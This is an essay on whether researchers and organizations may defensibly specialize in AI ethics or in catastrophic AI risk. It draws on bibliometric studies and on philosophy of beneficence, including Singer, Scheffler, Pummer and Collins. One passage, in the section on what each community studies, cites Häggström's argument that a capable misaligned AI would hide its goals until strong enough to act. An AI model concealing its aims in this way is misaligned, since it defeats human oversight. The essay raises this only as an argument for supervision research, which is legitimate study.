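# Is specialization between AI ethics and catastrophic risk work morally defensible?

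## The two communities and the moral question

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms of AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance, the abuse of workers who prepare training data, and a lack of accountability. Catastrophic risk work, which its practitioners usually call AI safety, is research and advocacy on very large-scale harms from AI, such as people losing control of a highly capable system or a terrorist using one to build a weapon that kills thousands. Most people in either community work on one set of harms and leave the other to somebody else. Specialization means doing this knowingly. Whether it is morally defensible depends on what people owe to those they could help but don't.

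### What each community studies

Conference papers give a fair first picture of the two communities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) used a language model to sort nearly 70,000 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. Papers counted as AI ethics if they dealt mainly with harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or unaccountable decisions. They counted as AI safety if they dealt mainly with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. Fairness and discrimination made up 42% of the ethics papers, and privacy and surveillance another 23%. Of the safety papers, 72% were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching it to behave as intended).

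Few papers in this literature focus on either community's best-known worry. Of 4,226 ethics papers, only 27 had surveillance and policing as their main topic. Of 2,182 safety papers, 28 dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. These counts probably understate the work on these topics, because conference papers are only part of each community's output. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every specialist works on the harms that make headlines.

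A typical problem in AI ethics comes from health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US hospitals used to identify patients for extra care. It ranked patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm scored Black patients as healthier than they were, and too few of them got the extra care. Using cost as a stand-in for illness caused this harm without anyone having to intend it, and the researchers needed data on real patients in a working system to find the problem.

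A typical problem in catastrophic risk work is how to supervise a system that is better at its task than its supervisor. Developers now train models partly on human judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes "debate", one proposal for when they no longer can. An AI system defends its answer against an opponent, often a copy of itself, while a human judge watches. The hope is that the judge can see which side held up under challenge, even if they can't assess the answer themselves. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) argues that such supervision might matter a great deal, because a capable system whose goals conflicted with ours would have reason to hide them until it was strong enough to act on them.

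The two communities also publish differently. AI ethics has its own conferences, chiefly the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), though Silva found that about two thirds of ethics papers appear at the general conferences on machine learning and language processing. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that catastrophic risk work has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its papers go to the general conferences, and much of the newest work comes out as preprints and blog posts. Several groups have measured how far apart the two literatures have drifted.

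### Overlapping labels and further factions

The two communities overlap, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call them "overlapping communities". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, link the ethicists' demand for transparency to the safety researchers' work on interpretability, since both respond to models that nobody can see into. Researchers in both communities now study jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get a model to break its own rules. Researchers also classify some topics differently. Silva placed social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety, and acknowledged that this was a choice. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, notes that some people treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as a third camp, while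 others put it inside one of the first two.

An older distinction divided the issues by time, into "near-term" and "long-term." In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping those terms because many leading experts thought the decisive breakthrough might come within the decade. The scale of a harm is also separate from its timing, since a mass-casualty attack next year would be both near-term and catastrophic.

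The public debate over AI also has more than two sides. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain coined the phrase "AI triad" for three of them: accelerationists, safetyists and skeptics. Accelerationists want AI to develop quickly and fear that regulation will stand in the way. The skeptics come close to AI ethics. According to the description of the Berkman Klein Center's public discussion *AI Triad*, they distrust talk of both salvation and doomsday and look at how AI deepens existing inequalities. By the middle of 2026, there were more than these three camps. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Jasmine Sun described "AI populists", who see AI as one more way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense, and who in the United States have mostly protested and voted against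 data centres. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds several camps among American conservatives alone. The largest includes most elected Republicans, who favour business and growth and oppose regulation but do not wholly ignore AI's ill effects.

These other factions matter to the moral question. If only two communities existed, one might pick up whatever the other gave up, but a concession may instead benefit accelerationists, who would rather nobody worked on either harm. Häggström observes that commentators have proposed allying each pair of ethics, safety and accelerationism against the third, and he favours an alliance of ethics and safety.

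### Who specializes

The moral question about specialization arises for people who accept that the other community is addressing a serious harm but still don't join it. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible is not a specialist in this sense, because they see no harm to set aside, and the argument to have with them is about evidence.

That person may be an individual, such as a graduate choosing a first job, who can weigh reasons, change their mind and answer for the choice. A charity, a company or a government institute can do something similar, because it has a board or a director, a procedure for making decisions, and the power to tell its members to carry them out. It makes sense to ask why an institute left discrimination out of its programme, because somebody there could have included it.

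It is harder to say whether a community can have duties. Nobody chairs AI ethics, and no vote could commit it to work on biological weapons or end its interest in facial recognition. *Group Duties* (Gendreau, 2020) reviews a book by the philosopher Stephanie Collins that gives the best-known account of why this matters. On Collins's view, only a group with a shared procedure for making decisions can have duties of its own, so a claim that a looser group ought to act has to be restated as duties of its individual members. If the members share a goal, each should play a part in a pattern of action on the assumption that the others will play theirs. Otherwise, each should do the best they can given what they expect the others to do.

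Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that this sorting into three fixed types of group can capture a messy social world, and would begin instead with what the people involved know about their situation. The AI communities give that doubt some support. AI ethics as a whole cannot decide anything, but the organizers of FAccT can decide which papers to invite, and a large funder can shift the work of hundreds of people. Some people are also trying to build joint institutions, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed its conference but thought it still leaned towards safety, and one found the opportunities for bridging the communities superficial. So when someone says that a community should have acted, it helps to ask which person or committee within it could have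 done so.

### Three complaints against specialists

Critics of specialization often conflate three complaints that need different evidence. The simplest is that specialists have skills, money or influence that would help address a harm, but use them elsewhere. This complaint holds only if the harm would otherwise get too little attention and the specialist could do something useful about it. A gifted cryptographer, for example, may have little to offer a campaign against biased hiring software.

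This complaint has a version that no single specialist can answer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when one group takes fairness and another takes alignment, neither may address the problems that involve both. Silva's survey reports, for example, that toxic speech filters and some kinds of alignment training, both meant to make models safer, harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this framed and published their work as ethics, so the people who build the safeguards may never see it.

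A more serious charge is that specialists make the other community's work harder. They may draw away funding, talent and public attention, or bargain away a legal protection that the others needed. Roytburg and Miller call the best-known form of this charge the distraction argument, which holds that concern with unlikely future disasters uses up finite resources that could have helped people suffering now. The argument became familiar in the dispute over two open letters in 2023. Its claim is causal, and it fails if attention to one kind of AI harm does not reduce support for work on the other. If the claim is true, it is worse than a charge of neglect, since most moral traditions judge doing harm more severely than failing to prevent it.

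Specialists can also present their part as the whole of responsible AI. Silva makes this complaint about leading developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. The frameworks centre on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who propose their own definition of "AI safety", explain that a label can do damage because the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert and whose concerns reach political discussion. One could fairly make the same complaint about a company whose "responsible AI" office audits for bias but has nobody thinking about mass-casualty misuse.

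These complaints don't always apply together. A researcher who quietly tests whether AI models can help with bioweapons leaves bias unaddressed but doesn't hinder or mislead anyone. A lobbyist who offers to drop a bill's rules on bias to save its rules on catastrophe does hinder someone, even if the lobbyist is honest about it.

### Terms from moral philosophy

The duty to aid is the duty to help others in need, including strangers. In Peter Singer's famous 1972 example, you pass a pond where a small child is drowning, and you ought to wade in even if you must sacrifice something to do so. Richard Arneson's *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* sets out the principle Singer drew from this example. If you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do so. The principle applies regardless of distance, so it covers the world's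 poor as well as the child. Not everyone accepts so broad a duty. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, describes a minimal view on which we must help only people to whom we stand in some special relation, and notes that it has trouble with emergencies in which we could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice.

The demandingness objection is that a moral principle is mistaken if it asks people to give up too much. For example, a nurse may finish a shift knowing that a hospice across town is short of staff. Helping there for the evening would do the patients more good than an evening at home would do the nurse, and the same will be true tomorrow and the day after. Noggle's *Give Till It Hurts?* (2009) quotes Singer's statement that people should give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. Many people take that as a sign that the principle is mistaken.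 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* reports general agreement that ordinary morality does not require severe sacrifice, but notes that the line between duty and ideal is often hard to draw.

Treating the duty to aid as an imperfect duty is one way to keep it without that result. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as helping others, but leaves latitude in when and how to act on it. A duty to repay a loan on an agreed day leaves no such latitude, but someone with a duty to help others may drive a neighbour to hospital in March, give blood in June and turn down a request in July without failing in that duty. Someone who never helped anybody would fail in it, even though no single refusal was itself wrong. Noggle uses the idea to look for a moderate answer to Singer.

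A collective duty is one that a group holds together and no member holds alone. Schwenkenbecher describes a trail ride on which one rider had a bad fall and the other two stopped to help. Suppose that moving her safely takes two people. Neither of the others can have a duty to carry her alone, since neither is able to, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody had to do anything. It seems natural to say that the two together ought to carry her, and that each ought to dismount and make clear that they are ready to help. Collins would describe even this case in terms of what each rider owes, because the pair have no established procedure for making decisions.

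The division of moral labour means assigning different moral tasks or values to different agents or institutions so that all are served. At a children's pool party, one parent might watch the water while another cooks. The cook is not neglecting the swimmers, because the other parent has taken on that job and is doing it. But if the cook sees that parent go indoors to answer the phone, being in charge of the food becomes a poor excuse for not watching the swimmers. Häggström speaks of an "existing division of labor" between AI ethics and AI safety, which accurately describes who does what. However, nobody assigned these roles, and it remains to be seen whether an arrangement that developed without agreement can excuse people in the way that an agreed one does.

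### Three questions

The question about specialization divides into three. First, is it permissible to focus on one kind of AI harm when a person or organization could also do something about another? Second, if it is, on what conditions? For example, must somebody else be covering the other harms, and must the specialist have checked? Third, what duties does the specialist still have regarding those other harms? Possible duties include passing on information, referring people to those who can help, not obstructing others' work and standing ready to join in. The cases apply these questions to agents ranging from one researcher to a national campaign. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues for something close to the last duty. Collins holds that individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate when together they could do more good than the sum of what each could do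 alone.

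## One researcher choosing between two jobs

Suppose a graduate in statistics has three job offers and can take only one. A legal charity wants someone to audit the algorithms that welfare offices use to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, and to find out whether those algorithms unfairly single out some groups. A research institute wants someone to test new AI models for behaviour that could lead to people losing control of them. A company wants someone to forecast demand for garden furniture. The pay and hours are the same. Assume for now that the graduate would do the audits and the control tests equally well, and that either of those two posts will stay empty if they turn it down.

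The furniture company example distinguishes two kinds of freedom. The graduate may be free not to spend a career helping strangers, but a graduate who does help may not be free to choose whom. Specialists need the freedom to choose whom to help, and many well-known arguments against demanding moral principles establish only the freedom not to help.

### Singer's principle and Scheffler's prerogative

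Singer's principle of aid does not require people to sacrifice anything of comparable moral importance. Thomas Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024), contrasts this with a stronger, consequentialist principle, on which people must always bring about the best outcome, judged impartially. Either principle rules out the furniture company, unless the graduate has some weighty reason to work there, but they can differ on the other two jobs. A consequentialist must take whichever does more good, however small the difference. Under Singer's principle, taking the control-testing job would mean sacrificing the audits, so the graduate may stay with them if what they would achieve is of comparable importance. The principle forbids the audits only if the control tests would prevent something far worse.

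One response to the demandingness objection is to look for a more moderate principle, but Noggle credits the political theorist James Fishkin with showing why one is hard to state. A principle that requires someone to save a life at a minor sacrifice becomes overwhelming when there are millions of such lives to save, and weakening it enough to avoid this would let people refuse to save even one.

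The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's answer was an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests extra weight, M. A person may decline to do what is best if M times their own loss is greater than the good they would have done for others. When M is 1, this is ordinary consequentialism, and as M rises, people have more freedom to pursue their own interests.

Noggle doubts that any value of M gives the right results. Suppose learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to someone as their own eyesight, and the lessons cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, an infection that blinds people, costs less than $2, so the same money could save the sight of 2,500 people. To justify the lessons, M would have to be 2,500 ÷ 0.25, or 10,000. But an M of 10,000 would also allow someone to refuse to buy a $1 bottle of water to put out a fire that was about to ruin a stranger's $10,000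 car.

Catastrophic risk work raises a further problem, because its stakes can be too high for any fixed multiplier to excuse a refusal. Theron Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), notes that on Scheffler's view you must make a sacrifice of any size if it would do enough good. Suppose the control tests had a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that would kill a billion people, which would save a thousand lives in expectation. If the graduate's sacrifice in taking the job were equivalent to a tenth of a life, M would again have to be 10,000 to excuse a refusal. These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts similar ones will find that the prerogative gives them little room to refuse.

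The prerogative also doesn't help with the choice between audits and control tests. If both jobs require the same sacrifice from the graduate, multiplying both sacrifices by M leaves them equal, and the graduate should still choose the job that does more good.

Other philosophers limit the total sacrifice a person can be morally required to make. Murphy sets the limit at the person's fair share. Noggle objects that someone who had reached such a limit could walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond and still count as beneficent.

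### Latitude over when to help, and over how

Noggle prefers the Kantian view that helping others is an imperfect duty. Critics often call this view too lax because a few small, occasional kindnesses might satisfy it. Noggle replies by considering what it takes to have an end. Someone for whom restoring an old bungalow is an important end won't work on it every free weekend. But if they don't touch it for years, despite having the time and money, we stop believing that they care about it. Ends can also be trivial, as when Noggle sometimes reads the cereal box at breakfast for no further purpose. Adopting other people's welfare as an end of that sort would not be enough. Their welfare should be a "ground project", one of the fundamental concerns of a person's life.

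Someone who spends forty hours a week on audits or control tests already does much of what this standard requires. Even the furniture forecaster might meet it by seriously helping others in some other way. But Noggle's end is the welfare of other people in general, so an auditor who cared about claimants and was indifferent to everyone else would have adopted the wrong end, however hard they worked.

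The Kantian philosopher Karen Stohr makes a similar distinction. She holds that we have latitude in how we fulfil the duty to help others pursue their ends, but none in the duty not to be indifferent to anyone as a person with ends of their own. When helping someone is the only way not to be indifferent to them, we must help. So a control tester can turn down an invitation to join a campaign about welfare algorithms. But if a neighbour whose benefits have stopped asks where to complain, and the tester knows, it would be hard to keep quiet without being indifferent.

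Being free to choose when to help does not obviously make someone free to choose a less effective way of helping. Suppose the owner of the bungalow can afford one of two builders, who quote the same price, but one would mend a window and the other the whole roof. An owner who cares about the house might still put off the work for a year, but it would be much stranger to choose the window over the roof for no reason.

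### Saving one when you could save five

Pummer applies this thought to charity, where the differences can be enormous. In a commonly cited example, $40,000 will either train a guide dog for one blind person in the United States or pay for surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma in 2,000 people in Africa. Pummer thinks it is false, though commonly assumed, that if it is up to you whether to give, it is also up to you where to give. He has raised this assumption with at least 300 people and estimates that about half found it plausible. His argument does not rely on consequentialism, since he grants from the start that people may sometimes do less than the best.

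Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) gives a version with small numbers. Six children are in deadly danger. You can do nothing, sacrifice your arms to save one of them, or sacrifice your arms to save the other five. The harm to you of losing your arms is c.

| What you do | Cost to you | Children saved | Pummer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Permissible |
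| Save the one | c | 1 | Wrong |
| Save the five | c | 5 | Permissible |

The argument for these verdicts has five steps:

1. The cost c is so large that you may refuse to pay it, even to save five lives. Saving nobody is therefore permissible.
2. What justifies saving nobody is that you avoid paying c.
3. Saving the one costs c and saving the five costs c, so the extra cost of doing better is c − c = 0.
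4. It is wrong to do something much worse than you could have done if the better act would cost you no more and all else is equal. Pummer calls this principle Avoid Gratuitous Worseness.
5. Saving the one is therefore wrong, although saving nobody is not.

Someone who had lost both arms saving the one child could hardly explain that saving the five would have cost them their arms.

Pummer admits that the conclusion is less intuitive here than in a case where the same sacrifice could save either one child or that child and another, because saving the five means leaving the one to die, which makes the better act worse for someone. He replies that the overwhelming majority of people think you must save five over one when neither rescue requires a sacrifice, and that adding the same sacrifice to each should make no difference. He also considers whether people may do as they like with what they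 own. But ownership would not entitle you to let a stranger die when you could save them without any sacrifice, so it is hard to see how it could entitle you to save fewer people when saving more requires no further sacrifice.

It still looks odd that a bystander who does nothing acts permissibly, while someone who gives up both arms to save only one child acts wrongly. It even seems to follow that a person who refuses to save the five ought to let all six die. The philosopher Joe Horton named this the all or nothing problem. His solution is that if you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason for not saving the five. You must then save the five, and if you won't, you should save the one.

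Pummer sees two difficulties with this view. It implies that nobody could go beyond the call of duty by making a sacrifice for others, because anyone who made one was willing to make it and so had a duty to. It also implies that if two people both keep their arms, one willing to give them up and the other entirely unwilling, only the willing one has done wrong.

His own solution is a conditional permission. You ought to save the five or nobody, but if you are not going to save the five, you may save the one. Suppose the graduate ought to choose control tests over audits if they choose either. It doesn't follow that they should forecast demand for garden chairs rather than work on audits once they have refused the control tests. A critic of specialists who shames them out of audits and into forecasting has made things worse.

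### How far the argument reaches

Pummer's argument applies to the graduate only if the audits and the control tests would require about the same sacrifice and one would do much more good. Pummer counts any loss to a person's well-being, projects, personal concerns or relationships as a sacrifice, so equal pay is not enough to make the sacrifices equal. If the graduate's sister lost her home because of a false fraud alert, giving up the audits would be a personal loss to the graduate even if both jobs paid the same.

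A small extra sacrifice is not enough to justify doing less good, though. Pummer imagines that you would lose an arm saving either group of people, but saving the larger group would also give you a mild sore throat. It still seems wrong to save the smaller group. He suspects that even a moderate setback to someone's projects would not excuse doing much less good, so long as their well-being did not suffer in other ways.

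Jeff McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, thinks it matters whether the choice comes before or after the sacrifice. He starts from a case of Shelly Kagan's in which someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry out only one. They did not have to go in, but once inside they have already taken the risk, so they must save the child because doing so requires almost no further sacrifice. McMahan then puts the child and the bird near different entrances, with time to use only one. Now the rescuer has to choose before taking any risk, and never has the chance to save the child with so little further sacrifice. It seems a bird lover may go in for the bird. McMahan thinks most charitable giving is like this second case, since donors choose a charity before they give the money.

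A graduate choosing a first job is in a similar position, because they have not yet made whatever sacrifices a research career involves. The reasoning applies more strongly to someone who has already made them, such as an employed researcher whose director lets them pick next year's project. If one project would do far more good than another, that researcher may have little excuse for choosing the lesser one.

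McMahan is right to be uneasy about his own conclusion, because his argument seems to allow a rescuer to injure somebody when another method would injure nobody and require the same sacrifice, provided that the rescue was optional. He suggests that choosing the lesser good might be wrong without being impermissible, but he is not confident that this is coherent. Pummer's conditional permission avoids that difficulty, since it lets people do some good without treating the lesser good as equally acceptable.

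*Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?* (Sinclair 2018) questions a more basic assumption, that people should do the most good unless the cost to themselves excuses them. It calls Pummer and Horton's approach "half-hearted non-consequentialism" because it keeps this assumption. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist would start from duties and from what particular people can claim from us. There might still be a conditional duty to help more people, but only where we are meeting such claims, and it might not always favour the larger number.

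The graduate's problem could change if we start from the claims people have on others. Someone whom a welfare office has wrongly accused of fraud has a claim against that office, but it is hard to see what claim they have on a statistician who has never dealt with either of them. If the graduate had helped to build the algorithm, however, they would owe its victims some repair, and the prospect of doing more good for other people would not simply cancel that obligation. Pummer's argument leaves such cases out because he assumes, for simplicity, that the reasons for giving come from benevolence and not from justice.

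In his later paper, Sinclair argues that the duty to rescue someone depends on whether you have registered their plight. For example, if George dials a wrong number and Roman, the stranger who answers, collapses during the call, George must get help even though Roman is in another state. A cyclist who fails to notice a child slipping through a school's faulty gate towards a river does no comparable wrong, even if he has warned the authorities for years that this was bound to happen. Most people's knowledge of AI harms is closer to the cyclist's general knowledge of the danger than to George's knowledge that Roman needs help. Unlike most control testers, an auditor with an open case file is aware of a particular person in need.

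Awkwardly, this view would let specialists limit their duties by never looking at the other community's work. Sinclair accepts that failing to look can be wrong, as when a parent does not check on a child in the bath. But parents are generally expected to pay attention, and AI researchers probably have no such settled expectation of one another.

*Effectiveness and Demandingness* (Berkey 2020) argues that conditional obligations to give effectively arise in only a narrow range of cases. The examples above suggest that one reason may be that real donors usually care more about one cause than another, so giving to each is not an equal sacrifice. Berkey does not conclude that people may give however they please. Some effective altruists, who want people to do as much good as possible with what they give, had hoped to defend their view without saying how much morality demands. Berkey thinks they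 must instead hold that well-off people have fairly demanding duties to help. Critics of the graduate who chooses audits are often in the same position. Unless the graduate is nearly indifferent between the jobs, the critics will have to return to something like Singer's principle and defend its demands.

### Autonomy in the choice of a career

In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Pummer (2025) defends career choices without relying on personal sacrifice. He asks why someone is morally permitted to become a musician when a career in medicine would save many lives and also leave the musician better off overall. Sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, because choosing medicine would not be a sacrifice overall.

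Pummer bases his answer on two kinds of reason. Strangers' needs constantly give us "requiring reasons", which make helping a duty unless something opposes them. A "permitting reason" can make it permissible not to help, without counting towards a duty to refuse. He argues that autonomy supplies permitting reasons when a person chooses between alternatives with different valuable features, such as creativity and wealth. These reasons are stronger the more the features differ and the more the person favours the ones they choose.

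A strong preference for one career doesn't justify choosing it over one that does more good if the two are otherwise almost the same. Music and medicine involve very different values, and choosing between them shapes decades of your life. Other things being equal, careers as a violinist and a violist are much more alike. If two careers differed only in whether you wore red or green glasses at work, except that the one with green glasses saved lives, you would have to take it, even if you strongly preferred red.

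Pummer's career examples compare a job that helps people with one that doesn't, so applying them to two helpful jobs takes some care. The graduate's daily work could be similar in either job, since both involve designing tests for software, running them and writing reports. If that is most of the work, the jobs resemble the violin and the viola. But an auditor might spend half the week with claimants and lawyers, while a control tester might spend it with machine learning researchers, and over thirty years these could become very different lives. Pummer gives special weight to differences of this kind, because autonomy is above all about shaping your own life.

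People more often defend the choice by saying that audits serve fairness and control tests serve survival. Those benefits go mainly to strangers, and Pummer is stricter about benefits to others than about benefits to yourself. He imagines you driving a bus whose only passenger is on the way to an interview for a career in music. You can save someone's life by donating a dollar, but only if you slow down, and then the passenger will miss the interview and go into medicine. Pummer thinks you could drive on if the interview were your own, but not for the passenger's sake if you both only mildly prefer music. To favour one value over another in other people's lives, you need more than a mild preference for it, and it helps if they care about it too. A graduate could meet this standard if they were deeply committed to the fair treatment of claimants, who presumably want it as well, but not if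 they just liked the sound of the job.

### What the graduate may do

Suppose the graduate believes that a year of control tests would do five times as much good as a year of audits, and has no strong feelings about either job. Choosing the audits on a whim is hard to defend. The graduate would sacrifice little by running the control tests, and could appeal to autonomy only if the two working lives would differ a good deal and the graduate were choosing on that basis. If the graduate has cared about welfare claimants for years, choosing the audits is much easier to justify. A consequentialist would still object, and so might Singer, but the graduate would have to give up a serious project and has a strong interest in shaping their life around it.

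The figure of five has to measure what this graduate would achieve, which can be very different from the importance of the problem. Suppose an average statistician would do one unit of good in a year of audits and five in a year of control tests. If the graduate is ten times better than average at audits, because they know benefits law and speak the claimants' languages, their year of audits is worth ten. Avoid Gratuitous Worseness then counts against the control tests, even though the two harms are unchanged. The number of people already working on each problem also matters, since an extra person usually adds less when many others are working on it.

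Motivation matters in two ways. A bored control tester may do poor work and leave after a year, which reduces the good they do, and years of boredom are also bad for the tester. But some aversions don't justify choosing the less useful job. McMahan describes a racist who is willing to make a great sacrifice to save a white person and could save a black person too, with no further sacrifice except enduring his own repugnance. That repugnance does not justify letting the black person die. On a much smaller scale, a graduate might avoid the audits because they look down on people who claim benefits, or avoid the control tests because they find the people who do them embarrassing. Even if they really disliked the job, this would be a poor reason for doing much less good.

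The graduate has the most freedom to choose when there is real doubt about which harm is worse. Pummer's principle applies only when one option is much worse than another, and he accepts that there may be no single best charity, but instead an "upper set" of options that are all better than any outside it but can't be ranked against one another. They might be roughly equal, too different to compare, or so uncertain that we have no idea how they compare. Audits that could restore people's income this year and control tests that might slightly lower the chance of a vast disaster are good candidates for such a set. A graduate who has looked into both and cannot rank them may choose either.

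They do have to look for evidence about both jobs, however. McMahan notes that even philosophers who think donors must do the most good ask only that people act on information they could reasonably acquire. A graduate who refuses to read about loss of control because the audits sound more appealing can't then use uncertainty as an excuse. The same goes for someone who dismisses evidence about welfare algorithms because no such algorithm could end civilization.

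Pummer's argument is strongest within a single field, where attachment to a cause makes less difference. Someone devoted to fighting blindness loses nothing they care about by choosing an effective blindness charity over a wasteful one. If two charities offer the graduate a job auditing welfare algorithms, and only one has ever persuaded a welfare office to change anything, a graduate devoted to claimants has a reason to join that one. Silva found very few conference papers devoted to either community's best-known worry. For many researchers, then, the choice of problem within their own field may deserve more scrutiny than the choice of field.

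People can also contribute outside their jobs. Pummer points out that donors can usually split their money, and that attachment to a cause may justify giving it some of the money but not all. The graduate has to choose one job but can still divide their donations and free evenings between the two causes. If they love auditing but think loss of control is the graver danger, they could take the auditing job and donate to the institute they turned down.

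### Whether organizations can plead demandingness

The legal charity and the research institute also made choices when they decided which posts to advertise. The graduate may refuse some jobs because of what they would have to give up, but it is less clear that the charity may refuse to take on control tests for the same reason.

Collins argues that a duty is never too demanding for a group with its own procedure for making decisions, such as a state, a business or a charity. She denies that a duty asks too much of such a group if carrying it out would ask too much of the members or frustrate the group's own deep and permissible preferences. When people say that a duty asks too much of an organization, she thinks we should take them to mean that the organization is unable to perform it or that performing it would burden others.

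The arguments that gave the graduate some freedom support her. Scheffler's prerogative protects a person's own interests, Noggle allows for other ground projects, and Pummer's argument from autonomy is about shaping one's own life. A charity has no life of its own in that sense. If its trustees say that adding control tests would be too demanding, it is fair to ask for whom. Perhaps the caseworkers would have to work every weekend. That is a serious objection, but it is about the caseworkers' lives, and the charity could meet it by hiring more staff.

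An organization can still have good reasons to specialize. A charity with four lawyers and no machine learning researchers can't test an advanced model next month, though this excuse weakens if it has five years and the money to recruit. Donors may have given expecting their money to help claimants, and claimants halfway through an appeal would suffer if their lawyer moved to another programme. The founders might also be heartbroken to see their life's work turn into a testing laboratory. Their loss counts, but it is unlikely to outweigh a much larger benefit to other people, and it is a weak reason if the founders left long ago. The charity would usually have a stronger case if it showed that its lawyers achieve more by concentrating on audits.

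## A research field split into two literatures

A charity that concentrates on audits relies on others to deal with the harms it leaves out, and many AI researchers rely on one another in the same way. Those who study biased algorithms can say that others are studying loss of control, and vice versa. If dividing the work prevents more harm than having everyone study the worst harm, specialists have a defence that doesn't depend on what they would otherwise have to sacrifice. Two studies have measured how far apart the literatures are, and philosophers of science have modelled when a field benefits from dividing its researchers.

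### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords typical of safety or ethics, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. The rest were almost evenly divided, with 2,874 on safety and 2,959 on ethics.

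They then built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with just one paper in the collection. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors on the same side. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

The 83.1% figure appears to exclude the 51% of authors in the network who had worked on both sides and counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own field. Those percentages combine to give 83.1% only if one ignores every collaboration that involves a mixed author. The figure therefore seems to show a deep split only within the half of the network that works wholly on one side.

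The mixed group may also be smaller than it looks. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so someone who wrote about explaining unfair loan decisions could count as mixed without having thought about catastrophe.

The claim that a few people connect the two sides is weaker. According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration would therefore appear in any network where a few people write with many others.

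Distance in the network gives a similarly modest result. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer on average to safety researchers than to each other. Co-authorship also doesn't measure who reads whom, and people may learn a good deal from papers they would never have helped to write.

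### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers in each field write about the other. Their sample of 3,555 papers includes 1,775 from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. The other 1,780 are safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high on each scale sorts the papers into four modes, except for 19 whose full text was not available online.

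| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Radical confrontation means directly trying to discredit the other side. It can expose unquestioned assumptions, but it can also turn into personal attacks. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the substance of the disagreement, perhaps by dismissing it as community drama and going back to technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, each side pursues its own agenda and acknowledges the other only rhetorically. They might run a joint project in which one team handles fairness and the other alignment, but neither asks how the two parts affect each other. Critical bridging means setting out where the fields disagree while looking in good faith for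 problems they can work on together.

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring also includes papers that never mention the other field, which is true of three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. The overall figure is therefore less damning than it sounds, since someone writing about fraud alerts in one welfare office may have no reason to discuss loss of control over AI.

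The scores are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

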